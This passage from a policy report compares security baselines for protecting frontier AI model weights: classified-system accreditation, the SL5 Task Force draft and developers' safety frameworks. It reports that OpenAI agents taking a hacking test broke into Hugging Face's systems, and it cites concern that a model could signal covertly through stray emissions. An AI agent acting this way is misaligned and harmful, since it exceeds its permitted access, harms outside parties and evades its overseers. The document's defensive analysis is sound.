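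Cloud providers that hold the military's Secret data need approval at Impact Level 6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for choosing controls, describes this level as four sets of requirements applied in order: first FedRAMP High, the demanding civilian standard, then CNSSI 1253, then the overlay for classified information, and then the Pentagon's additions. Where two sets conflict, the later one prevails. The provider runs the service on equipment separate from its public cloud, connects it to the military's Secret network instead of the internet, and has cleared staff operate it.

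An ordinary company could buy some of this protection, such as better walls and a separate network, but it could not issue government clearances or search government files.

### Do the rules fit model weights?

Accreditation rules for classified systems mostly don't apply to AI model weights by law. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, commissioned it or controls it. If a company trains a model with its own money, the weights are therefore not classified, even though they are extremely valuable. The main exception to this approach is nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design from the moment someone creates it, but no similar law covers AI.

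The contractor rules have the same limit. ISOO, the government office that oversees the classification system, describes the industrial programme as protecting classified information that governments release to companies. The operating manual also covers classified information that a contractor develops, so it could cover weights if a company trained a model on classified data or under a classified contract.

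A developer can't volunteer for the system either. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the developer and show that the developer needs access to classified information. Protecting the developer's own property isn't a sufficient reason.

Clearance requirements also create problems for AI developers. Investigations can take many months, and foreign citizens are normally ineligible. If 400 of a developer's 1,000 researchers were foreign citizens, the developer would have to keep them away from the weights, however trustworthy they were. Limiting access to fewer people would make the weights safer, but some of the excluded researchers might be the ones who know how to find a fault in a training run or a weakness in the security software.

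An official approves a system based on a written description, but researchers change their code many times a day. If every change needed fresh approval, work would stop. The official could instead approve the process for changing the code, such as automatic tests and a second person's review, and examine individual changes only when they affected security. The Pentagon hopes to do roughly this with continuous monitoring. Approving the process would remove most of the delay, but the official would then rely on those tests to catch malicious code.

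Checking training data for hidden attacks is harder than moving it into a closed network. At 10 gigabits a second, 100 terabytes would cross a one-way link in about 22 hours. CNSS's lists do not cover connections between networks with different levels of secrecy, so the developer would need another overlay. Chips in the same protected room can exchange data freely, but traffic between buildings normally needs approved encryption or a hardened, alarmed conduit. If two data centres exchanged 10 terabits a second during training, and each encryption device handled 100 gigabits a second, the developer would need 100 devices at each end.

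Running a finished model fits accreditation rules much more easily than research does. In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude models in Palantir's Impact Level 6 environment. A model in that environment has fixed weights and a limited group of users, whereas a research cluster produces new weights every few hours and hundreds of people want to experiment with them.

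### The case for borrowing them anyway

Of the candidate baselines, only the accreditation rules for classified systems are established requirements designed with state attackers in mind. RAND's lists also consider such attackers, but they are only recommendations. The people who write and enforce the classified rules can see intelligence about foreign spying that neither RAND nor NIST's public reviewers can see. The rules are also supported by experienced assessors, approved equipment and builders who know how to construct the required rooms.

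The Foundation for American Innovation found that developers and data centre operators either treat an AI cluster like an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, without a consistent, proven way to check them. Accreditation would at least require someone to test the controls and record the gaps.

ODNI tells intelligence agencies to accept each other's assessments as far as practical and to test only what differs in the new setting. AI developers could avoid repeated work in the same way. If several rented space in the same approved data centre, they could rely on one assessment of its walls, guards and power supply, then assess their own software separately.

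Some of ICD 705 is good practice for protecting something other than model weights, much as the 30-centimetre lift limit from Sizewell B was good practice for a different reactor. Soundproof walls keep conversations from being overheard, which does not help protect a two-terabyte file of weights. They would be more relevant in a room where researchers discuss training methods. Shielding against stray signals could be worthwhile both there and where the weights are stored.

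The accreditation rules for classified systems are relevant to a developer that needs to withstand attacks by a state, if someone selects the parts that protect weights. The legal framework of secrecy, sponsorship and citizenship is much harder to transfer, although it gives the government its power to vet people and enforce the rules.

### Losses from classified networks

Large losses can still occur inside this system. In 2016 a CIA software developer copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools from a classified network, and WikiLeaks began to publish them in March 2017. A CIA task force concluded that he had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. A two-terabyte set of model weights would fall within that range.

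The task force called the unit's daily security practices "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, the unit had no effective controls on removable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were open to people who didn't need them. The network had no monitoring of user activity, so the CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force added that if a foreign state had received the files and kept them secret, the agency might still not have known.

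It also found that the CIA had long let its operational teams run computer systems outside the control of the central IT office, because they wanted speed and specialised functions. The case is therefore weaker evidence against accreditation itself, since the ordinary controls were missing. The same could happen at AI developers, whose research teams have the same reasons to want an exemption.

The other loss came from a more conventional setting, a secure facility at a base on Cape Cod. Jack Teixeira, a junior IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, worked there and posted classified documents online for months before his arrest in April 2023. That December, the Air Force inspector general reported that people in his unit knew of up to four times he had looked at intelligence he didn't need, and that some had deliberately failed to report what they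 knew. Earlier reporting would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The facility also had no controls to monitor what people printed, and staff on night shifts could work alone for hours.

A clearance, a secure room and a separate network did not stop either man, because both already had access. Controls on copying, alerts for unusual use or a two-person rule might have stopped them. However, two cases are too few to estimate how often such systems fail. The US government has many classified systems, and the public mainly hears about leaks that someone publishes. Successful thefts by foreign states are more likely to stay secret or go unnoticed.

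As the losses also show, an authorization means only that an official judged the remaining risk acceptable on the evidence available that day. A serious theft could still happen a month later.

### Who accepts the risk

HSE sets one minimum for every firm in the relevant situation, whereas in an American intelligence agency one official decides whether each system's risk is acceptable. That official is normally the agency's own chief information officer, who works for the organisation that wants the system.

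As safeguards against this conflict of interest, the assessor and the official must be different people, and the official answers to the head of the agency. People often see authorizing officials as an obstacle or a mere "bureaucratic signature", and *Stewards of Mission Risk* (Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026) calls this view a harsh misrepresentation. It would be a fair description, though, of an official who never refused a system. Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz are all former defence officials, and Letteer was an authorizing official for the Marine Corps.

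The official accepts risk on behalf of other people. According to NIST's control on authorization, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, this includes risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation. ODNI therefore requires the official to be a government employee. HSE's rule has no equivalent role, because an employer can't accept a danger on behalf of its workers and must show that it has reduced the danger far enough. Under the American system, a security chief at an AI company could accept a loss to the shareholders, but would have no obvious authority to accept the risk that a thief uses the model against a hospital.

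ODNI also brings in cost at a different point, by telling the official to weigh budget and schedule alongside security, the agency's mission, civil liberties and other concerns. The agency should then accept only the minimum risk it needs for the system to do its job. This test of necessity has no disproportion factor and doesn't require the agency to put a price on the harm. The mission can outweigh security. Nextgov's *ODNI* (2008) reported that the first version of the directive advised managers to accept less security if this produced better intelligence.

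NIST's method might let a developer drop the control that would cost $30 million, but HSE's rule would not. Under CNSS's rules, an agency can't remove the control for lack of money, but the official may still let the system run without it if the gap is recorded with a date for fixing it, which the official could later extend. CNSS is therefore stricter than NIST about the list of controls but gives more room than HSE to operate a system that doesn't meet it.

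### How the rules fare against HSE's conditions

The classified rules use different vocabulary from HSE, but their idea of good practice is similar. CNSS defines a best practice for national security systems as a method that the national security community has generally accepted as the standard way to deal with an identified risk. This is very close to what HSE means by an established standard, except that the community consists of government agencies protecting their own secrets.

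| HSE's condition | Rules for classified systems |
|---|---|
| Outside recognition | Strong for government secrets, none for a company's own weights |
| Clear scope | Clear, but it normally excludes privately owned weights |
| Risk, cost and feasibility weighed | Partly, because each authorizing official weighs cost again |
| Engineering before procedures | Mixed: separate networks and shielded rooms, but heavy reliance on vetting |
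| Specific enough to follow | Yes for rooms, and CNSS fills in some of NIST's blanks |
| Kept current | CNSS updates its lists as needed, but the main instruction dates from 2022 |

The main obstacle to applying the accreditation rules to privately owned AI models is the rules' scope. Congress could extend the rules to certain privately owned models, or an agency could apply them to a single developer through a contract. Either would also have to provide clearances for the developer's staff or decide what to accept instead.

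A regulator could borrow individual rules without waiting for that. It could require that the controls be tested by someone other than the person who approves the system, and that a named official accept each remaining gap in a signed statement. For a model whose theft could harm the public, that official should work for the government.

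## The SL5 draft standard

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force's draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026) already borrows its goal from RAND's top security level, its format from SP 800-53 and its model for buildings from the intelligence agencies' ICD 705. A private AI developer could apply the draft without a government sponsor.

### Who wrote it, and for what

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the Task Force as a project inside the institute, an American non-profit. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, lead it and wrote the draft with four colleagues. About 100 people in a technical group, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators, helped develop and test the proposals. A separate group of executives advised on direction.

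The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Thiergart and colleagues add that a listed contributor doesn't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. Senior people gave advice, but being listed doesn't commit either company to building anything.

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It mainly has in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for internal research than for serving customers. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

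This deadline determined what went into the first version. Its 43 controls are mostly for buildings, chips and staff, because a developer can't arrange these quickly when the need becomes urgent. It still lacks most of the ordinary protections for highly secure systems. The complete standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for Secret data in the cloud, so a developer that met only the 43 controls would not be at SL5.

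The draft is an overlay, so each entry reprints a NIST control, adds guidance and sometimes fills in values that NIST leaves blank. Several entries are controls that NIST left out of even its high baseline, such as preventing exfiltration and requiring two people to approve an action. *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the latest revision to 4 June 2026, though the version number is still 0.1.

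### Enclaves inside an isolated network

The design starts with a network that has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, including offices. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one shouldn't expose the data.

This network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the most capable models and the machines that train and run them. The developer decides which models are capable enough to need an enclave. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

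Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers can still experiment quickly in the outer network. If a model designs an experiment, the code it writes also runs in the outer network, in a confined environment away from the weights.

Customers could not reach a model on this network over the internet. A company that relied on revenue from customers would have to sell access to another model, so the design suits a model that the company already plans to use only internally.

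An isolated network still needs training data from outside, and an attacker could plant material in that data to corrupt a model. The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. This is one of their three main open questions, along with whether private staff vetting can be sufficient and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state.

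### How long a copy would take

Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave. This limit is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail and nobody notices the attempt. It relies on the weights being large, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts those of a leading model at hundreds of gigabytes or more.

The draft gives no figure for the limit, and neither does the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, the June version of this control. Developers are to set one according to the model's size and the threat. Here is how long a thief would need at two possible limits, using the whole connection without interruption:

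| Limit on outgoing data | Two-terabyte model | Same model compressed to 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |

Security staff would have weeks to notice a theft at the lower limit, but a thief could finish over a weekend at the higher one. The thief would then still have to get the copy out of the outer network.

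Automated research makes it hard to keep a low limit on outgoing data. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model work in an enclave, and each sends out 50 words a second at six bytes a word. Together they need 24 megabits a second, enough to carry out the whole two-terabyte model in about eight days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or by sending only a general plan that weaker models outside the enclave would follow. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Otherwise, the developer needs different controls.

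The limit also does little to protect small secrets. If staff move weights between sites on encrypted drives, anyone who steals a drive needs only the key to read them. A typical 32-byte key would cross even the slower connection in less than a millisecond. The draft therefore requires special hardware to store the keys on the AI chips, and lists operations involving keys among those that should need two people's approval.

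Developers who train one model across several sites would face the greatest disruption. They would have to carry large updates between enclaves on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues call this idea speculative and acknowledge that multi-site training may be infeasible.

### Chips that shut out their host

AI chips, or accelerators, sit in a server run by an ordinary processor, called the host. In a conventional design, an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. The draft calls for accelerators that can prevent this themselves:

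1. The weights arrive at the accelerator encrypted.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory.
3. It decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts whatever has to leave, and only then lets the host back in.

The accelerator must also reject unsigned code, encrypt its traffic with other accelerators and resist physical tampering.

Commercial chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory, and that manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the host's processor, which suggests the idea is workable.

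A harder problem is that an attacker might leak data by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. The accelerator could accept operations only in an approved order, or the operations could be bundled into larger programs that someone has checked. It is not yet known whether either solution would work for ordinary training and research.

A developer can't add these features to a finished chip, so it has to persuade the manufacturer to include them during design. That is why they appear in the first version of the standard.

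### The company as its own accreditor

The draft applies ICD 705's requirements for walls, alarms and shielding to buildings that protect a company's most capable models and related secrets, rather than classified information. The company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the building instead of a government official, and the company's own vetting replaces government clearances.

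Some of the borrowed rules are very demanding. For example, racks in the enclaves must weaken stray radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues worry that spies could pick up these signals and that an advanced AI model could use them to communicate secretly. A developer concerned only about theft of weights and keys, and not about sabotage or stolen research, may adopt fewer of ICD 705's rules.

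Vetting has five tiers, called Sensitivity Levels (SenL):

| Tier | Examples of what it involves |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic checks, a confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people entrusted with the weights, and restrictions after they leave |

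Staff at every tier fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest.

A private company can copy the form more easily than the government investigation that accompanies it. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley et al.) describes how a trained official judges the findings from government files against common guidelines. Automated checks continue afterwards and cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and other subjects. An employee with secret ties to a foreign intelligence service might pass every check a company can lawfully make. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) adds that false statements to government investigators can have legal consequences beyond losing a job.

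An advantage of private vetting is that a company can apply it to foreign researchers who couldn't normally get a clearance. But the Task Force hasn't yet worked out equivalent checks for people from different countries, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict monitoring.

The tiers also create a practical difficulty. SenL-5 is intended for the few people entrusted with the weights, but the draft requires it for anyone who enters the protected rooms without an escort. Every computer on the outer network must be in one of these rooms. If 300 researchers with lower tiers worked there and each escort could watch ten, the company would need 30 escorts at a time. It could instead put most researchers in SenL-5, but then the top tier would no longer be small.

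The June revision gives government a larger role. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* now offers a choice between a formal partnership that uses government investigators and the private tiers. It says the partnership gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority.

After the revision, the company's own security chief or site manager still approves the building under the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*. The company therefore chooses which models need protection, vets the staff and certifies the premises. Unlike an authorizing official in an intelligence agency, its security chief can't accept risk on the public's behalf. The security chief would also be under great pressure to approve a data centre that had already cost billions of dollars.

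The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* includes the question of whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification probably doesn't provide meaningful assurance against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Requiring an outside assessor would help, and the Task Force could do that without changing the technical design.

### Ready by 2029?

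Gekker and colleagues are less optimistic about the timetable. They estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. Counting from their paper's publication in July 2026, a developer would reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest.

Three of the paper's authors appear in the draft's acknowledgments, so the longer estimate comes partly from people who know the project. Two of the three work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations, as the paper discloses.

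The Task Force could still be right to start with the slowest work. Suppose stronger walls and shielding would cost $50 million to build into a new data centre, but $300 million to add after it was finished. Building them in from the start would be cheaper on average if the chance of needing them was more than one in six, even before counting the delay from adding them later.

Other preparations cost much less. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post, proposes laying spare network cables in advance and recording, with employees' consent, which websites they rely on. A developer could learn more from these records about what an isolated network would disrupt, without slowing anyone's work yet.

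### Good practice or best practice?

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, current best practices at leading AI developers do not reach SL5. The complete standard would therefore go beyond best practice, which ONR tells its inspectors not to treat as the legal minimum.

HSE can recognise a practice that few firms follow as relevant good practice if it has weighed the risk and cost and found the practice feasible. Nobody has weighed these for the SL5 draft, and some of the equipment it requires doesn't exist.

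| HSE's condition | SL5 draft standard |
|---|---|
| Outside recognition | No regulator has recognised it, and companies certify themselves |
| Clear scope | The attacker is clear, but each developer decides which models are covered |
| Risk, cost and feasibility weighed | Not yet, with no published costs and several unsolved technical problems |
| Engineering before procedures | Strong, especially the data limit and the chips, though vetting still matters |
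| Specific enough to follow | Detailed for buildings, but with no figure for the data limit |
| Kept current | Revised in June 2026, but still an incomplete first version |

The missing figure is easier to supply than the missing chips. Gekker and colleagues argue that standards for isolating weights should specify controls with measurable properties. A regulator could, for example, set a maximum share of the model that may leave in a month, then test whether developers can work within it.

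A regulator could also recognise individual controls before the whole standard is ready. Two-person approval, entrances with interlocking doors and paired encryption devices all use existing technology, so they do not depend on a new generation of chips, though a regulator would still have to weigh their costs.

The rest of the draft is more useful for the second step of HSE's rule, the search for further measures. A developer planning a data centre for its most capable models could go through the 43 controls and ask why it should not adopt each one. It could easily justify leaving out a chip that nobody makes. To leave out shielding that would cost six times as much to add later, it would need to show that even the lower price of including it from the start was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

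## Developers' own security commitments

The SL5 draft is meant for a developer that wants to be ready by 2028 or 2029. The leading AI companies have published commitments about how they protect their models now, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework". In a typical framework, the company lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to stronger protection, including for the weights, once a model has them. HSE can recognise a practice that an industry has settled on by itself, so the commitments these companies share might form a baseline without anyone writing a new standard.

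The idea of frontier AI safety frameworks came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks as of that December. Twenty companies had agreed to publish one. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each company still decides most of what it promises.

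### What each company promises

The table shows what five companies promise about protecting weights. The Microsoft and Amazon entries describe the 2025 frameworks that METR compared.

| Developer | What triggers stronger protection | Attacker named | Controls named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Existing protections (ASL-3) or better |
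| OpenAI (April 2025, May 2026) | A "High" rating for biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | External and internal adversaries, of no stated strength | Encryption, approval by several people, restricted outgoing traffic, outside audits |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Serious help with weapons, hacking or manipulation; speeding up or automating AI research | Insiders and well-resourced criminals at the lowest level, rising from there | The goals of RAND's levels, with example measures |
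| Microsoft (2025) | A "high" or "critical" rating for weapons, hacking or autonomy | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | Encryption, restricted access, layered defences, simulated attacks |
| Amazon (2025) | Crossing a critical threshold for weapons, hacking or automated AI research | Not specified | Measures against unauthorised access to weights |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the only one of the five to assign a RAND level to each dangerous ability. It recommends "Security Level 2+" (SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups) for weapons, hacking and manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. The framework adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so its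 SL3 doesn't include RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights.

Google DeepMind accepts that a state might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking, but expects automated defences to reduce the harm. It concludes that higher security, with its "costs to innovation", is probably not warranted. HSE weighs risk against sacrifice in a similar way before it recognises a practice. But Google DeepMind gives no figures, and it is weighing its own costs against a risk that falls mostly on other people.

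OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, requires security practices for models rated High, including layered defences, access only for those who need it and regular outside audits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It adds that OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit and may require several people to approve access. Neither document states how many people have access or how strong an attacker the controls should stop.

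Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing measures, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For a model that could fully automate AI research, it again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. Its own plan includes detailed logs of critical development work and "moonshot" research into better security, but does not specify a security level.

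The companies also disagree about which abilities matter. OpenAI would rate a model "Critical", the level above High, if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and would require safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind would recommend SL2+ for such a model. Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for hacking.

### Promises that depend on competitors

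All three companies leave themselves room to do less if their competitors do less.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to judge that lowering them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind's exception is broader. It can accept security below its recommended level if that matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

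Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It would delay a model that could automate AI research until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained, but only if it was clearly ahead of its competitors. If every competitor with such a model had strong protections, Anthropic would delay until its protections matched theirs.

A reasonable argument for these exceptions is that a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download an equally capable one, so an expensive control brings little benefit. Even if the equally capable model is a competitor's secret, a thief who finds one company well protected can try the competitor instead. Google DeepMind therefore says that its recommended levels will be of limited use to society unless the whole field adopts them.

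However, HSE wouldn't let a chemical plant leak because the plant next door leaked more. A competitor's poorly guarded model may also never be stolen, in which case good security at Google DeepMind would still have prevented a theft. The exception can also become circular. Suppose three companies each have a model that calls for SL4 but protect it at SL2. Each can point out that its security matches the others', so none of them has to improve.

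Anthropic has committed to making "a significant effort" to match a competitor's protection if it is much better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. This resembles relevant good practice, because firms can learn from one another what is feasible. But Anthropic decides whether the protection is better and affordable, and it doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up.

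### How the promises changed

Anthropic's promises used to be firmer. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company store or deploy a model that needed ASL-3 protection only after the protection was in place. The policy has changed in three main ways since the first version in September 2023:

- **October 2024.** Anthropic replaced detailed ASL-3 requirements with outcomes to achieve, so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more.
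- **May 2025.** It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence.
- **February 2026.** It rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic made the May 2025 change because it thought the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. But a single stolen copy posted online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, even if a jailbreak is the more likely route. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic announced eight days later that it had put ASL-3 into effect. After the change, ASL-3 required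 protection against fewer insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

Anthropic explained the 2026 rewrite by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also doubted that it could reach the highest levels of security alone, since RAND had found that protection against the most capable states would need government help. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

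OpenAI's commitments on securing model weights became more detailed over time. In the December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said only that it would tailor security to high-risk models to prevent theft. In the April 2025 version, it added a list of required practices and said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities.

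On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. It had strengthened its controls in the meantime, but it had to design some of them after the model existed.

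Google DeepMind added recommended security levels to its framework in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version raised the recommended level for misuse risks to SL2+.

The companies publish their revisions and usually explain them, and some of the explanations are good. But they can lower their own standards without outside approval, whereas under HSE's rule a firm that found a control unnecessary would have to persuade a regulator before it could treat the lower standard as good practice.

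### Who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately. If the decision relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewers could confirm that Anthropic had published every required report without checking whether a criminal group could steal the weights.

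Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must have an outside expert review the full text. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. This review is the strongest outside check in the three frameworks, although Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval.

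OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind relies on its internal governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* generally welcomes the new version but criticises its limited external accountability.

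### What the companies do in practice

A custom consists of what firms actually do, and most of the public evidence about that comes from the firms themselves.

When Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls. They included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them. It didn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a thief would need to copy the weights out.

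A few weeks before the Astra announcement, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also isolated risky work from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of standing access rights. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds stronger encryption and protection for weights, and a pause in any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

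The Hugging Face incident was a break-in by a model rather than a theft of weights, but a thief could also use a way out of a research network to steal weights. OpenAI's May framework said that models ran in closed environments with "restricted egress by default" (limits on outgoing connections), but within months agents had reached another company's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The research environment was therefore less protected in this respect than the products, even though researchers use the newest models there.

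The May framework also said that OpenAI encrypted its weights. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed encryption among the increased protections for Astra's checkpoints, the copies saved during training. OpenAI may have encrypted only finished models before, or it may have switched to stronger encryption, but the two documents don't show which.

OpenAI's new monitoring, which looks for data theft among other things, could be nearly useless or very effective at stopping the theft of model weights, depending on a limit on outbound transfer speed that OpenAI has not published. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff are expected to stop the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes, before the first alert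 was due. At 1 megabit a second, the thief would have less than a thousandth of the file after an hour.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and on 18 August a significant number of research projects were still waiting to meet the new requirements. For anyone setting a baseline, this shows that a leading developer can bear the added expense and delay and continue to release models. It also shows that a company will sometimes slow down without an order from a regulator, although OpenAI did so after a serious incident.

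Audits provide some independent evidence. OpenAI is certified under ISO 27001, an international information security standard, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm tests over several months whether a company's controls work as described. These checks can expose a company that ignores its own rules, but they are not designed to show whether the controls would stop a crime syndicate with $1 million, because the company largely chooses which controls the auditor examines. Simulated attacks are more informative. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences.

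Outside estimates of the RAND security level that developers have reached are informed guesses. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from April 2025, placed its fictional leading company at about SL2 in early 2026. Gekker and colleagues estimated that reaching SL3 would take about a year, which implies that a typical developer was still below it in July 2026. Neither estimate rests on a published test of a company's defences. If they are right, current practice falls short of the SL3 that Google DeepMind recommends for models that substantially speed up AI research, and well short of the SL4 that Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend for models that automate that research.

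### When a custom is good enough

Courts have long had to decide whether a firm was careful enough if it followed its trade's common practice. The best-known American case is The T.J. Hooper (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast from Virginia when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply them.

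Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices, and that the courts must decide what care requires. Suitable radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and at least one tug company had equipped its fleet with them. Hand also noted that there was no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not.

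Limits on outgoing data are in a similar position. At least one leading developer says it has them, RAND recommends them, and other companies either don't mention them or don't say how strict they are. After a theft, a developer without such limits would find it hard to argue that they were impossible. It could more plausibly argue that a strict limit, unlike a radio on a tug, would have disrupted its work for an uncertain benefit, because the experts RAND consulted disagreed on that point.

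English law gives custom somewhat more weight. In Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (1968), the judge said an employer may follow a recognised and general practice that others have used for a substantial period "without mishap", unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it is clearly bad. An employer must also keep reasonably up to date, and one that knows more than average about a risk may have to do more than average. The Supreme Court applied these principles in Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011), which concerned factory noise.

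The average employers in Baker could point to an official code with a measurable noise limit. AI developers that rely on their own frameworks have no official code or comparable numerical limit to point to. Their practices are only a few years old and have changed several times, and the Hugging Face incident makes it harder to claim that they have worked without mishap.

These cases were about compensation after an injury or loss. A court could rule in 1932 that tug owners should have carried radios in 1928, and other owners could then install them before the next storm. A similar ruling about model weights would come after a thief had a copy that nobody could recall. HSE's method suits this problem better, because a regulator can decide before anyone is harmed that a trade has lagged.

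### Is the overlap specific enough?

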